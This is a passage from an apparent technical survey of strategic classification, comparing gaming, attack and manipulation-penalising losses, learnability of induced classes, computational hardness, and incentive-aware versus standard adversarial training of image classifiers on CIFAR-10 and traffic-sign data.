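| Gaming, reach known to be 30 | none |
| Gaming, reach between 20 and 30 | more than 10 points |
| Gaming, reach between 0 and 30 | more than 30 points |
| Penalising, reach 30 | more than 30 points |
| Attack, reach 30 | more than 60 points |

If the reach might be zero, the lender has to allow for true positives who can't move at all, so it needs the same gap as under the penalising loss.

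Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a less contrived population, in which the two classes form equally common bell-shaped clusters. If each centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the best rule errs on 2.3% of people. By their formula, the error rises to about 8% if the reach is misjudged by one standard deviation, and to about 25% if it is misjudged by two. When the cost of manipulation is low, a small mistake about that cost can cause a large mistake about the reach. If acceptance is worth 1 unit, a cost of 0.01 per point gives a reach of 100 points, while a cost of 0.02 gives a reach of 50. In their calculations, the additional error grew rapidly towards 50% as the number of features increased.

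For the penalising loss, Lechner and Urner have a more reassuring result about lenders that use the wrong manipulation graph. The true loss of a rule is at most twice its loss under the assumed graph, plus a distance between the two graphs. For any rule in H, the graphs disagree about a refused person if one lets that person reach acceptance and the other doesn't. The distance is the largest share of people about whom they disagree under any single rule. It depends on where people stand as well as on how similar the costs are. For the people at 649 and 651 it is 100%, because they can all reach a threshold of 675 if they can move 30 points, and none of them can if they can move only 20.

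### How the algorithm returns to one-sided attack

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's algorithm learns linear rules, which accept x when βᵀx ≥ 0 for a vector of weights β (leaving out the constant term). It uses a hinge loss, which also charges for answers that are only narrowly right. With labels 1 and −1, the loss is

max{0, 1 − y(βᵀx + u‖β‖\*)}.

Here u is the longest move worth making, measured in the norm that defines the costs, and ‖β‖\* is the most that a move of length 1 can add to βᵀx. The costs affect the loss only through this one number, so the algorithm can quickly find the worst cost function for a given rule.

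The term u‖β‖\* raises the loss on true negatives and lowers it on true positives. The second effect makes the loss non-convex, so a standard algorithm may stop at a poor solution. Under attack the term would raise the loss for both labels, and the problem would be convex.

To restore convexity, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty of λu‖β‖\*, which discourages rules that rely on features people can easily change. They prove that this works for every cost function if λ is at least the share of true positives. At the smallest such λ, the penalty comes to u‖β‖\* per true positive, which cancels the reduction in loss from moving. Any true positive with a nonzero hinge loss then has a loss of 1 − βᵀx, penalty included, as if they had not moved. The penalized objective therefore treats these people much as Lechner and Urner's one-sided attack does.

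After T steps, the algorithm comes within order 1/√T of the lowest worst-case value of this penalised loss on the sample. The guarantee covers only cost functions in the chosen set, so the lender has to choose a set large enough to include the true one, but a larger set usually weakens the guarantee.

### Agents who help the learner

Preparing for an attack is most wasteful when agents want the correct answer. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) gives the example of a recommendation system whose users adjust their profiles to get better recommendations. Sundaram and colleagues' preference r is then 1 for agents whose true label is positive and −1 for those whose true label is negative, the reverse of its values under attack.

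In the example with scores from 0 to 10, suppose everyone tries to be classified correctly. With a threshold of 4, people between 4 and 5, whose true label is negative, lower their scores to be refused. With a threshold of 6, people between 5 and 6, whose true label is positive, raise their scores to be accepted.

| Threshold | Error if agents want the correct answer | Gaming loss | Attack loss |
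|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Levanon and Rosenfeld call a problem incentive-aligned if some rule in H errs no more often after people respond than the best rule in H does when nobody moves. The lending example meets this definition even under gaming, since a threshold of 6 makes no errors. The definition depends on what the learner can achieve, so a problem can be incentive-aligned even when agents want only to be accepted.

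They also found a problem with training directly on manipulated features. Vorobeychik argued that adversarial training works with any method of generating manipulated inputs, which would let a lender reuse an attack algorithm by changing only how the inputs move. But when moving farther is worse for agents, they stop as soon as they reach the boundary. The margin between the boundary and the manipulated data is then zero for every rule that makes anyone move, so maximizing the margin can't separate the good rules from the bad ones.

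Levanon and Rosenfeld instead measure how far the original features are from a point where the final outcome would change. In easy synthetic problems, their method and training on the manipulated features both reached roughly the best possible accuracy with all the data, but theirs needed fewer examples. In a harder problem, training on the manipulated features never reached the best accuracy. So a lender can reuse the idea of adversarial training, but it may have to change the loss as well as the inputs.

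In a test with real coat ratings and simulated user behaviour, the method improved accuracy by 6.4% over a standard hinge loss when each user could draw on 24 past experiences. The improvement was smaller when users adjusted their profiles by a different criterion from the system's.

Agents can also help by actually improving. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, compare the outcome with the true label at the point an agent moves to, instead of at its starting point. In the lending example, every threshold from 5 to 6 then has zero error, because anyone who moves up to the threshold becomes a sound borrower. The lender can reach exactly zero error from a finite sample, since it only has to place the threshold within this range.

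The attack theorems don't always extend to this setting. In one of Attias and colleagues' examples, the qualified people fill the interval from ¼ to ¾ except for one unknown point, and everyone outside the interval can move anywhere. A rule that accepts the unknown point may draw all the outsiders there, where they remain unqualified. No learner can avoid an expected error of about 25%, even though the class has finite VC dimension. A rule with zero attack loss would still be safe, because it gives nobody a reason to move.

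The table lists what a gatekeeper can do under each condition.

| Condition | What it permits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule in H has an attack loss near zero | Using an attack learner unchanged, whatever agents want | Few people may be within reach of the boundary |
| True positives are honest, or their manipulation counts as harm | One-sided attack learning for every class of finite VC dimension | The learner may have to be improper |
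| Moves are transitive | Publishing ĥ, so that nobody needs to move | Ĥ may still be too complex to learn |
| The gatekeeper accepts only incentive-compatible rules | Ordinary ERM on honest features | The error can be about 50% with balanced classes |
| The true costs lie in a known set | Minimising the worst gaming loss over that set | Zero loss with thresholds needs a gap wider than the uncertainty about reach |
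| Agents want the correct answer | Using their moves to improve accuracy | An attack learner ignores this help |
| None of these, but Ĥ has finite VC dimension | ERM on the gaming loss | The gatekeeper must know the reachable sets |

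## Classes for which manipulation does little statistical harm

The classes that gaming made unlearnable accept isolated points whose exact positions encode the whole rule. Real gatekeepers are more likely to use linear rules, decision trees or neural networks. For these, the induced class usually has a finite VC dimension, sometimes no higher than that of the original class, so a lender can learn from a reasonable number of examples. The lender may still be unable to compute a good rule, and whether it can depends heavily on what the applicants want.

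### Linear rules with the same costs for everyone

A linear rule accepts x when w·x + b ≥ 0, where w contains one weight for each of the d features. Suppose everyone pays the same price for the same change, measured by a norm such as straight-line distance. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't alter the rule, so we can scale them until a move of length 1 adds at most 1 to w·x. The cheapest move to the boundary then costs |w·x + b|, and an agent with preference r gets outcome 1 exactly when

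w·x + b ≥ −r.

If r is positive, the rule accepts people who fall short of the boundary by up to r. If r is negative, it rejects people who are past the boundary by less than |r|. When all agents have the same r, the boundary shifts, and the induced class is still the class of linear rules.

With mixed preferences, the boundary is in a different place for each r, but this doesn't allow more patterns of outcomes. Sundaram and colleagues proved that for any bounded set of preferences, linear rules on d features have a strategic VC dimension (SVC) of d + 1, the same as their ordinary and adversarial VC dimensions.

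A single feature is enough to see why. Three applicants have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and preferences r₁, r₂ and r₃. A linear rule accepts everyone on one side of a cutoff, and it can be either side, so w is 1 or −1. Let sᵢ = w·xᵢ + b + rᵢ, so that applicant i ends up accepted when sᵢ ≥ 0. The terms in w and b cancel in

s₁ − 2s₂ + s₃ = r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃.

The right-hand side of the equation is the same for every rule, so the left-hand side must be too. But the left-hand side would be positive if a rule accepted the outer two applicants and refused the middle one, and negative if a rule did the reverse. At least one of these patterns is therefore impossible, whatever the three preferences are. Any d + 2 applicants with d features satisfy an equation of this kind, so the rules cannot shatter them.

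The dimension is also at least d + 1, because we can take d + 1 points that linear rules shatter and spread them so far apart that nobody can reach the boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld use the same idea to show that gaming never lowers the VC dimension of a class that has finite VC dimension and stays the same when all features are rescaled, such as polynomial rules and most neural networks.

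The SVC can be lower if some changes are free. If agents can alter one feature at no cost, any rule that gives weight to that feature lets everyone get the outcome they want. Only rules that ignore the feature can tell people apart, so the SVC falls to d.

### When costs differ between people

The result for linear rules depends on everyone having the same norm. Sundaram and colleagues also proved that if each person has their own norm, linear rules on two features can have infinite SVC, even when everyone wants acceptance equally.

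For three applicants, the construction places all of them at the centre of a circle and eight points on the circle, one for each subset of {1, 2, 3}. Applicant 1 can reach a polygon whose corners are the four points for subsets that contain 1 and the mirror images of those points on the opposite side of the circle. The polygons for applicants 2 and 3 are built the same way. For any subset, a straight line can separate its point from every other corner. A rule that accepts only the point's side of the line accepts exactly the applicants in the subset, because only their polygons cross the line. The eight lines produce all eight patterns of acceptance, and the same design works for n applicants with 2ⁿ points.

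These rules are straight lines, so the code is now in the reachable sets instead of the rules. The construction also makes the adversarial VC dimension infinite when reachable sets differ between people. The class is unlearnable only because of gaming, though, since linear rules have a finite ordinary VC dimension.

### Separable costs

Hardt and colleagues avoided this kind of complexity by assuming what they called a separable cost:

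c(x, z) = max{c₂(z) − c₁(x), 0}.

Here c₂(z) is the effort of presenting z, and c₁(x) is a reduction in that effort that depends on the agent's real features x. An agent who values acceptance at r can reach every point z with c₂(z) < c₁(x) + r. Of any two agents who want acceptance, the one with the higher limit c₁(x) + r can reach every point the other can. No rule can then accept the agent with the lower limit and refuse the other, so the SVC is at most 1.

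Agents who want to be refused form a second ordering of the same kind. Among any three agents, at least two want the same outcome, and no class can produce all four patterns on those two. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the SVC is at most 2 for every class H, provided that nobody is indifferent. (An indifferent agent stays put, so the SVC would be at least the ordinary VC dimension of H.)

The theorem even covers the class of all possible rules, which nobody could learn if applicants did not manipulate. Learning is easy here because, when everyone wants acceptance equally, every rule has the same effect as some threshold on c₁(x), so the lender is in effect only choosing a threshold. A rule's threshold is set by the accepted point that is easiest to reach. If c₁(x) is a poor predictor of repayment, no rule will be accurate.

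The assumption is also hard to believe in many settings. Sundaram and colleagues point out that for any two feature vectors, a separable cost makes it free to move from one to the other in at least one direction. For example, if one student averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, and another the reverse, at least one of them could pass for the other at no cost.

### Rules and reachable sets that formulas can define

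Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjectured in 2025 that when a norm measures the cost of manipulation, gaming never makes a learnable class unlearnable. A year later, Filmus and colleagues refuted this with a class of VC dimension 1 on the real line. In the same paper, they proved that a very large family of classes, including most of those used in practice, remains learnable under gaming.

It requires one formula that defines which points a rule accepts and another that defines the reachable sets. The formulas may use real constants, addition, multiplication, the exponential function and comparisons, combined with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". All rules in H share the same formula and differ only in k adjustable numbers. For linear rules these are the d weights and the constant, so k = d + 1.

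The induced classifier accepts x when there exists a z in N[x] that h accepts. This condition is another formula of the permitted kind, with the same k adjustable numbers. Filmus and colleagues then use two earlier results. Wilkie proved that any set of real numbers definable by such formulas consists of finitely many points and intervals. Johnson and Laskowski proved that, when this holds, a class with k adjustable numbers can label m points in at most C·mᵏ ways, for some constant C. Since 2ᵐ exceeds C·mᵏ for large enough m, the induced class has finite VC dimension.

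In the realisable setting, ERM on the gaming loss therefore needs at most order

(k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε

examples, where K depends on the formulas. The theorem gives no value for K, because Wilkie's proof is not constructive, so a lender can't use it to decide how much data to collect. If the formulas contain only polynomial comparisons and no "for all" or "there exists", there is an explicit limit. The VC dimension of the induced class is then at most of order k² d log D, where D grows with the number and degree of the polynomials.

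One of their examples allows different people to have different reaches. Applicants have two features, and they can move any distance up to the second one, which represents their resources. Those with negative resources can't move at all. Suppose the first feature is a score, the second is savings, and the lender accepts people with

3 × score + 4 × savings > 20.

Moving by one unit in the best direction adds 5 to the left-hand side, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. Someone with positive savings can add 5 × savings, and so gets the loan if 3 × score + 9 × savings > 20. Someone in debt still has to meet the original condition. The induced boundary is a line with a bend where savings are zero. Letting reach vary between applicants does no harm here because a short formula determines each person's reach, whereas the polygons around the circle need a longer description as the number of applicants grows.

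The decimal code is consistent with the theorem in the same way. For any fixed number of applicants n, a formula can list all the accepted points, but there are about n2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. The logarithm of that number and the induced dimension both grow in proportion to n. The unlearnable classes contain such codes for every n, and no single formula of the permitted kind can define them all.

Filmus and colleagues apply their theorems to decision trees with polynomial tests, to neural networks with a fixed architecture and standard activation functions, and to several measures of distance. The main exclusion is patterns that repeat without end, such as their example of a reachable set that contains every y with |sin(y − x)| ≤ ε, which consists of infinitely many separate intervals. The class built from the fractional part of √2 · a · y is excluded for a similar reason, since defining it requires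 picking out all the whole numbers. Features in real data have a limited range, so a pattern in them repeats only finitely many times, and a formula can list the repetitions.

The qualitative guarantee also holds for attack. The condition "every point in N[x] is accepted" is a permitted formula too, so the outcomes of agents who want to be refused have finite VC dimension, as does the attack-loss class. For definable classes, plain ERM therefore works against both gaming and attack, and the lender doesn't need an improper learner.

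### What gaming does to a curved boundary

A finite dimension guarantees that the lender can come close to the best rule in H, but gaming may have made that rule less accurate. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld studied how gaming reduces the best rule's accuracy when the boundary is curved and everyone can move by a distance α.

Gaming makes accepted regions grow by α in every direction, and refused regions shrink. With a reach of 1, an accepted disc of radius 2 has the effect of a disc of radius 3, and a refused disc of radius 2 has the effect of a disc of radius 1. In general, a smooth stretch of boundary with curvature κ ends up with curvature

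κ/(1 + ακ).

The size of the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary. The curvature is positive if the circle's centre is on the accepted side and negative if it is on the refused side. Gaming lowers the curvature from 1/2 to 1/3 for the accepted disc and from −1/2 to −1 for the refused disc. It therefore flattens the boundary where it bulges into the refused side and sharpens it where it bulges into the accepted side.

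Gaming removes some features of a rule. A refused disc of radius ½ has no effect when the reach α is 1, because everyone inside can get out. If a narrow corridor joins two large refused areas, gaming removes the corridor and leaves two separate areas. Sharp corners of an accepted region turn into arcs of radius α.

Some patterns of outcomes are impossible under any rule. Suppose the lender wants to accept everyone in a disc of radius 0.9α and no one else. To accept the person at the centre, the lender must accept some point within α of them, and everyone within α of that point can then move to it and be accepted too. Those people fill a disc of radius α, which is too big to fit inside the target disc. Neural networks can approximate almost any boundary when nobody moves, but they can't approximate every pattern of outcomes when people game the rule.

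The loss of accuracy can be large. In one of Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's examples, people stand at the whole numbers and their true labels alternate. A rule that also alternates is perfect without manipulation. Under gaming, no rule is right about more than a share of

½ + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋

of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a reach of 10 this is about 55%. In a less extreme simulation with two bell-shaped clusters, the best achievable accuracy fell below 100% as the clusters moved together, though it remained well above what linear rules could achieve. Gaming therefore weakens the case for complex rules without removing it.

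Gaming can increase or decrease complexity. For accepted regions that are polytopes (shapes with flat sides) with v corners in d dimensions, the VC dimension after gaming is at most of order vd² log v, which matches the known order without gaming. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also generated random polynomial rules of degree 1 to 10 and looked for the lowest degree that could approximate each induced boundary. When the reach was small, the degree hardly changed. At larger reaches it rose, because new kinks appeared in the boundary. At the largest reaches it fell for the high-degree rules, because gaming had removed most of their detail.

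### Why preferences matter for computation

Once the lender has enough examples, it still has to find a rule that fits them. In the agnostic setting, this is NP-hard for linear rules even without manipulation, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Sundaram and colleagues therefore consider the realisable setting, where linear programming can find a rule that fits the sample if nobody manipulates.

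Let r measure how much a data point wants to be accepted. A problem is called adversarial if every true negative has r ≥ 0 and every true positive has r ≤ 0. It is essentially adversarial if every true negative's r is at least as high as every true positive's. Attack meets both conditions. Gaming with equal preferences meets only the second, because the true positives want acceptance too.

With the same norm for everyone, the lender needs w and b such that w·x + b ≥ −r for every true positive and w·x + b < −r for every true negative. These conditions are linear, but they are correct only if w is scaled so that the most a move of length 1 can add to w·x is exactly 1. The weights with this scale form a curved surface, like the surface of a ball, and optimising over it is hard in general. Optimising over the whole ball is easy, but the resulting w may be too small, and the conditions then allow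 for longer moves than people can make.

For essentially adversarial problems, the lender can repair such a solution. Suppose w is half the required size. Doubling w and b gives w·x + b ≥ −2r for true positives and w·x + b < −2r for true negatives. Now choose a number t that is at least as high as every true positive's r and no higher than any true negative's. Adding t to b gives

w·x + b ≥ −2r + t ≥ −r for true positives, and w·x + b < −2r + t ≤ −r for true negatives.

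These are the original conditions, and w now has the right size. A suitable t exists exactly when the problem is essentially adversarial, so such problems can be solved in polynomial time.

Without the condition, the problem is NP-hard even when every applicant's cost of changing features is the straight-line distance moved. The proof encodes the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each of the d numbers in the list becomes a feature. One set of applicants forces every weight to lie between −1/√d and 1/√d. Because the weight vector must have length 1, each weight must equal one of these two extremes. Three more applicants lie on a line, with a true negative between two true positives. A linear rule can classify all three correctly only if the numbers with positive weights and the numbers with negative weights have equal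 sums. A fast algorithm for finding the lender's rule would therefore also solve the partition problem quickly.

Every applicant in this construction wants to be accepted, with preferences close to 1, 2 or 4. So the hardness arises even within gaming, where all agents want the same outcome. It occurs when some true positives want acceptance more than some true negatives do and can therefore move further. A lender might well face this situation, for instance if the borrowers most likely to repay also have the most money to spend on improving their scores.

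Even essentially adversarial problems are NP-hard when each person has their own norm. Preferences and costs affect the problem only through their ratio, which determines how far each person can move. The proof therefore lowers the true positives' preferences and costs in the same proportion, which makes the problem essentially adversarial without making it easier. Adversarial problems can still be solved in polynomial time, because how far each person can move only adds to the margin by which the rule must classify them correctly, and such margin requirements are convex.

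| Costs | Preferences | SVC of linear rules | Finding a linear rule that fits the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same norm for everyone | Essentially adversarial | d + 1 | polynomial time |
| Same norm for everyone | Any | d + 1 | NP-hard |
| A different norm for each person | Adversarial | can be infinite | polynomial time |
| A different norm for each person | Essentially adversarial | can be infinite | NP-hard |

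The second and third rows show that the two kinds of difficulty are separate. In the second, a modest sample contains enough information, but the lender may not be able to compute a rule from it. In the third, the lender can quickly find a rule that fits the sample, but the SVC does not guarantee that the rule will work on new applicants. The hardness results apply only to ERM, and Sundaram and colleagues left open whether some other learner could succeed efficiently.

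There are fewer guarantees beyond linear rules. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best possible rule under gaming is NP-hard in general. A common response to such results is local search, which makes small improvements until none is left. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that this can fail too, because finding a rule that can't be improved by changing its answer at any single point is PLS-hard. Researchers believe that PLS-hard problems have no efficient algorithm.

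Neural networks also make it harder for the lender to work out how each applicant would respond. With a linear rule and straight-line distance, a formula gives the response. With a neural network, the lender must search N[x] for an accepted point. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) uses gradient descent to search for the lowest-cost accepted point. The network must accept the point and the move must be worth its cost, and the method turns each requirement into a penalty whose weight increases while that requirement is unmet. The search is certain to find the best response only if there are no worse local optima where it could get stuck, and a neural network doesn't guarantee that.

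Geary and colleagues discard any result that fails either requirement. Every case of successful gaming they find is therefore real, but their search may miss others. A lender that used the search to estimate the gaming loss would count too few errors on applicants whose true label is negative and too many on those whose true label is positive. Training with this method improved accuracy under gaming on several common datasets, so useful progress on ordinary problems is possible despite the worst-case results.

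## What is lost by preparing for the wrong opponent

A gatekeeper that trains a neural network must choose which manipulated inputs to train it on. If it includes changes that nobody would make, the network may get worse at its main task for no benefit, and if it leaves out changes that people do make, those people will fool the network. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2025) measured both mistakes on image classifiers. Image classification suits the question because each image has many possible wrong labels, and an opponent may want only some of them.

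### Incentives as a matrix

Ehrenberg and colleagues describe an opponent by a matrix with a row for each true label and a column for each label the classifier could output. Each entry is the opponent's gain from that combination. In the simplest case the entries are 0 or 1, with 0 on the diagonal because the opponent gains nothing from a correct answer. For example, someone who wants cars to drive through a stop sign gains if the classifier outputs "speed limit" but not if it outputs "no entry".

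Let T(y) be the set of wrong labels that the opponent gains from when the true label is y. The classifier makes a strategic error on (x, y) when

h(x) ≠ y, or h(z) is in T(y) for some z in N[x].

The first condition is there because an image that the classifier already gets wrong stays wrong, since this opponent has no reason to correct it. If T(y) is empty for every y, strategic error is the same as clean error, the error on unmanipulated images. If T(y) contains every wrong label, it is the average attack loss, or adversarial error. Adding a label to T(y) can create new errors but can't remove any, so for every classifier

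clean error ≤ strategic error ≤ adversarial error.

The worst possible matrix therefore has a 1 everywhere off the diagonal, and this is the opponent that adversarial training prepares for.

When there are two labels and the opponent gains only if the classifier accepts someone whose true label is negative, the loss is exactly Lechner and Urner's manipulation-penalising loss. Gaming doesn't fit the ordering, because a creditworthy borrower whom the lender refuses would gain from being correctly accepted, and will change their features to achieve that.

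A gatekeeper seldom knows the matrix exactly. Ehrenberg and colleagues let it specify an incentive uncertainty set, which contains every matrix it considers possible, and try to defend against all of them. If the set contains the worst matrix, this is ordinary adversarial training. A smaller set can help even when the gatekeeper is still quite uncertain. Suppose an opponent could get 20% of the cat pictures classified as dogs and a different 15% classified as deer. An opponent who wants any error can then get 35% of them misclassified. One who wants only one of the two labels can get at most 20% misclassified, and this limit holds even if the gatekeeper doesn't know which label the opponent wants.

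Strategic training works like adversarial training, except that it generates only the changes an opponent in the uncertainty set would want to make. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method for unknown manipulation costs has a similar structure, but in their setting the gatekeeper knows what people want and is unsure how far they can move.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

The main experiments in *Adversaries With Incentives* used three network architectures, including VGG and ResNet18, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and GTSRB has photographs of German traffic signs.

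On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained only on clean images classified 93.1% of clean test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 79.8%. The gatekeeper loses these 13.3 points even if no opponent ever appears. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, for attacks that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the average drop in clean accuracy was 7.6 points when the architectures were the same or similar. The largest drop in that comparison was 15.8 points, so 13.3 is on the high side. The most robust model, a much larger network, classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly.

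The next opponent gains only from changing the broad category, so it gains from making a cat look like a truck but not from making it look like a dog. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy on manipulated images after training for this opponent and after adversarial training.

| Training | Opponent wants a different broad category | Opponent wants any error |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 73.4% | 33.4% |
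| Adversarial | 67.4% | 45.5% |

The strategic network is 6.0 points better against the opponent it was trained for, but 12.1 points worse against a full adversary. The loss occurs because the network was not trained to resist attacks that make it classify cats as dogs.

On GTSRB, strategic training with incentives based on categories of signs did better than adversarial training even against a full adversary, for both VGG and ResNet18. This is odd because adversarial training prepares for exactly that opponent. If it found the best network for its objective on the whole population, no other method could beat it against a full adversary. Real training uses limited data and doesn't reach the best network, so an easier objective may lead to a better result. But the batch sizes also differed, so the incentives may not fully explain the result.

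The advantage isn't universal either. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, VGG gained nothing in one of the category-based settings. Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude that even mild knowledge of incentives can help, but that the size of the benefit depends on how the incentives relate to the structure of the task.

### Why unneeded targets weaken the needed ones

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that adversarial training does worse against the narrower opponent because many of the manipulated training images teach the network to resist changes that this opponent would never make. The adversarially trained ResNet18 classifies 79.8% of images correctly when nobody interferes. A full adversary lowers this by 34.3 points, while an opponent who wants a different broad category lowers it by 12.4. The remaining 21.9 points, nearly two-thirds of the full adversary's successes,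 are images that the attack could push only to another label in the same category.

Studies of which classes get confused under attack support this. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) found that errors under attack on CIFAR-10 were much more common among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs than between these animals and vehicles. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) found that the rate at which attacks made an adversarially trained ResNet-18 mistake vehicles for animals fell almost to zero. This is compatible with the 12.4 points above because the attack could succeed by causing any error, so it usually caused the easiest one. The result therefore doesn't show how well the network would resist an opponent who needs a specific wrong answer, such as "truck".

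The attack loss adds to the harm of preparing for the wrong opponent because it counts each image at most once. If an attacker can always get a certain cat classified as a dog, the attack loss on that cat is 1, whether or not the attacker can also get it classified as a truck. A learner that minimises the attack loss therefore gains nothing by blocking the change to "truck", even if that is the only change the real opponent wants. Strategic error counts only the change that opponent wants, so blocking it reduces the error on that cat from 1 to 0.

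Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, gave another reason, that a network has limited capacity and general robustness training uses much of it on unimportant changes. Their matrix records how much each error harms the gatekeeper, while Ehrenberg and colleagues' matrix records how much the opponent gains. These can differ, since an opponent may gain from an error that does the gatekeeper little harm. When the entries are 0 and 1, though, both matrices lead to training against selected wrong labels.

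Zhang and Evans trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of images they could not prove safe from harmful changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. When only misclassifying an animal as a vehicle counted as harmful, selective training reduced this share from 16.67% to 7.42% and the error on clean images from 31.80% to 26.65%. When only misclassifying a vehicle as an animal counted, the share fell from 12.07% to 8.00%.

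They also expected selective training to help most when few errors matter, and their results on handwritten digits mostly agree. When the only harmful error was reading a 4 as a 9, the share without a guarantee fell from 10.08% to 1.02%. When every misreading of an odd digit was harmful, which is half of all possible errors, the share fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%.

Part of the benefit needs no retraining. In randomized smoothing, the classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the correct label y comes up with probability p_y, and a wrong label k comes up with probability p_k. If p_y is the highest, no change shorter than

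(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_k))

can make k the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To rule out every error, k has to be the most common wrong label. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if only some wrong labels matter, k can be the most common of those, so the guaranteed distance is never shorter and often longer.

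For example, if the network labels a cat picture "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "truck" 5% at σ = 0.5, the guarantee against all errors reaches a distance of 0.19, because "dog" limits it. The guarantee against "truck" alone reaches 0.47. The network is the same in both cases, and the second distance is longer only because that guarantee covers just one wrong label.

Xin and colleagues also trained networks to strengthen these selective guarantees. When only one wrong label mattered for one CIFAR-10 class, their method guaranteed the right outcome at a distance of 0.5 for 92.4% of the relevant images, compared with 58.0% for the best general method, and overall accuracy was slightly higher. When all nine wrong labels mattered for one class, the share rose from 27.3% to 54.8%. Most of that second gain doesn't require their method, since an existing method reached 53.5% once they gave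 the sensitive class more weight in training.

This independently supports the claim that selective defence is easier, as does *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021), in which training separate networks for the broad and fine distinctions improved resistance to errors that cross broad categories. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) takes a more gradual approach, weighting each threat by how far apart the two labels are in a hierarchy of concepts. None of these works repeats Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments, and nobody appears to have published a replication as of December 2026.

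### The cost of guessing wrong

The table of ResNet18 results shows two possible mistakes. Preparing for a full adversary when the opponent only wants to change the broad category costs 6.0 points, and preparing for the narrow opponent when the real one wants any error costs 12.1. If p is the probability that an opponent is the narrow kind, strategic training gives the higher expected accuracy when

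6.0p > 12.1(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 67%. A gatekeeper that thinks the two kinds equally likely should still use adversarial training. This calculation gives every error the same weight. If a truck mistaken for a cat is much worse than a dog mistaken for a cat, strategic training becomes worthwhile at a lower p.

In Ehrenberg and colleagues' hedging experiments, a gatekeeper that is unsure of the incentives trains for a larger uncertainty set. For any fixed classifier, the highest error that an opponent in the set can cause is an upper bound on the error the actual opponent can cause, as long as the set contains the actual opponent. Enlarging the set makes that more likely but raises the bound. Hedging helps only if the gatekeeper can rule out some opponents. A set that contains both opponents in the table gives no compromise between them, because it includes the worst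 matrix and training for it amounts to adversarial training.

A gatekeeper that can't rule out any opponent could choose between the two trained networks at random. If it uses the strategic network a third of the time, its expected accuracy is about 4 points below that of the better network for whichever opponent it faces. Always using the same network could leave it 6.0 or 12.1 points below in the worst case, depending on the network. The 4-point figure holds even if the opponent sees which network it faces before attacking.

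Their experiments on over-defence concern a gatekeeper that guards against more than the opponent wants. In the extreme case, there is no opponent. Suppose, pessimistically, that a network trained only on clean images gets every attacked image wrong. With the ResNet18 numbers, adversarial training then raises overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of the images come from a full adversary. If the clean network gets some attacked images right, the break-even share is higher. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) similarly argues that many threats don't justify making a model robust, either because an attack is unlikely or because a measure outside the model would work better. The 23% threshold would be far too high for an application where one successful attack is a disaster, but it shows that adversarial training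 can lower overall accuracy when attacks are rare.

Overestimating what opponents know can also lead to a worse defense. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) simulated a ransomware attack on a computer network. The defender saw alerts, some of them false, and every response did some harm, such as taking a machine offline. Defenders that trained against a worst-case attacker learned worse policies, while those that trained against an attacker that was also learning did well even against fixed attack programs they had not seen in training. The attackers all had the same goal but differed in what they knew, so the result supports the general worry about pessimism but not the specific worry about incentives.

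A wrong model can also help. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a Stackelberg game with several steps, in which the leader learns more about the follower's intentions partway through and both sides then replan. It proves that a leader who starts with the wrong model can end up with a lower total cost than one who knows the truth, and in simulations of collision avoidance this happened in a non-trivial share of cases. The benefit depends on the replanning, so a gatekeeper that commits to one rule and finds the best rule for the true incentives can't do better by starting from false ones.

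### What chosen incentives leave open

In all the image experiments, the researchers chose the matrix and then programmed an opponent to follow it. The 6-point advantage is therefore evidence about training when the matrix is right, not about whether anyone attacking an image classifier wants animals misclassified as vehicles. Zhang and Evans, who used CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, concede that these are toy datasets with no obvious matrix that would correspond to a real security problem.

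Xin and colleagues' test on photographs of skin lesions has a more natural matrix. They weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. With their method, the classifier caught 41.3% of malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% with the best general method. But that matrix describes harm to patients. Nobody gains by having their own cancer missed, so the test can't show whether people with real incentives behave as a matrix predicts.

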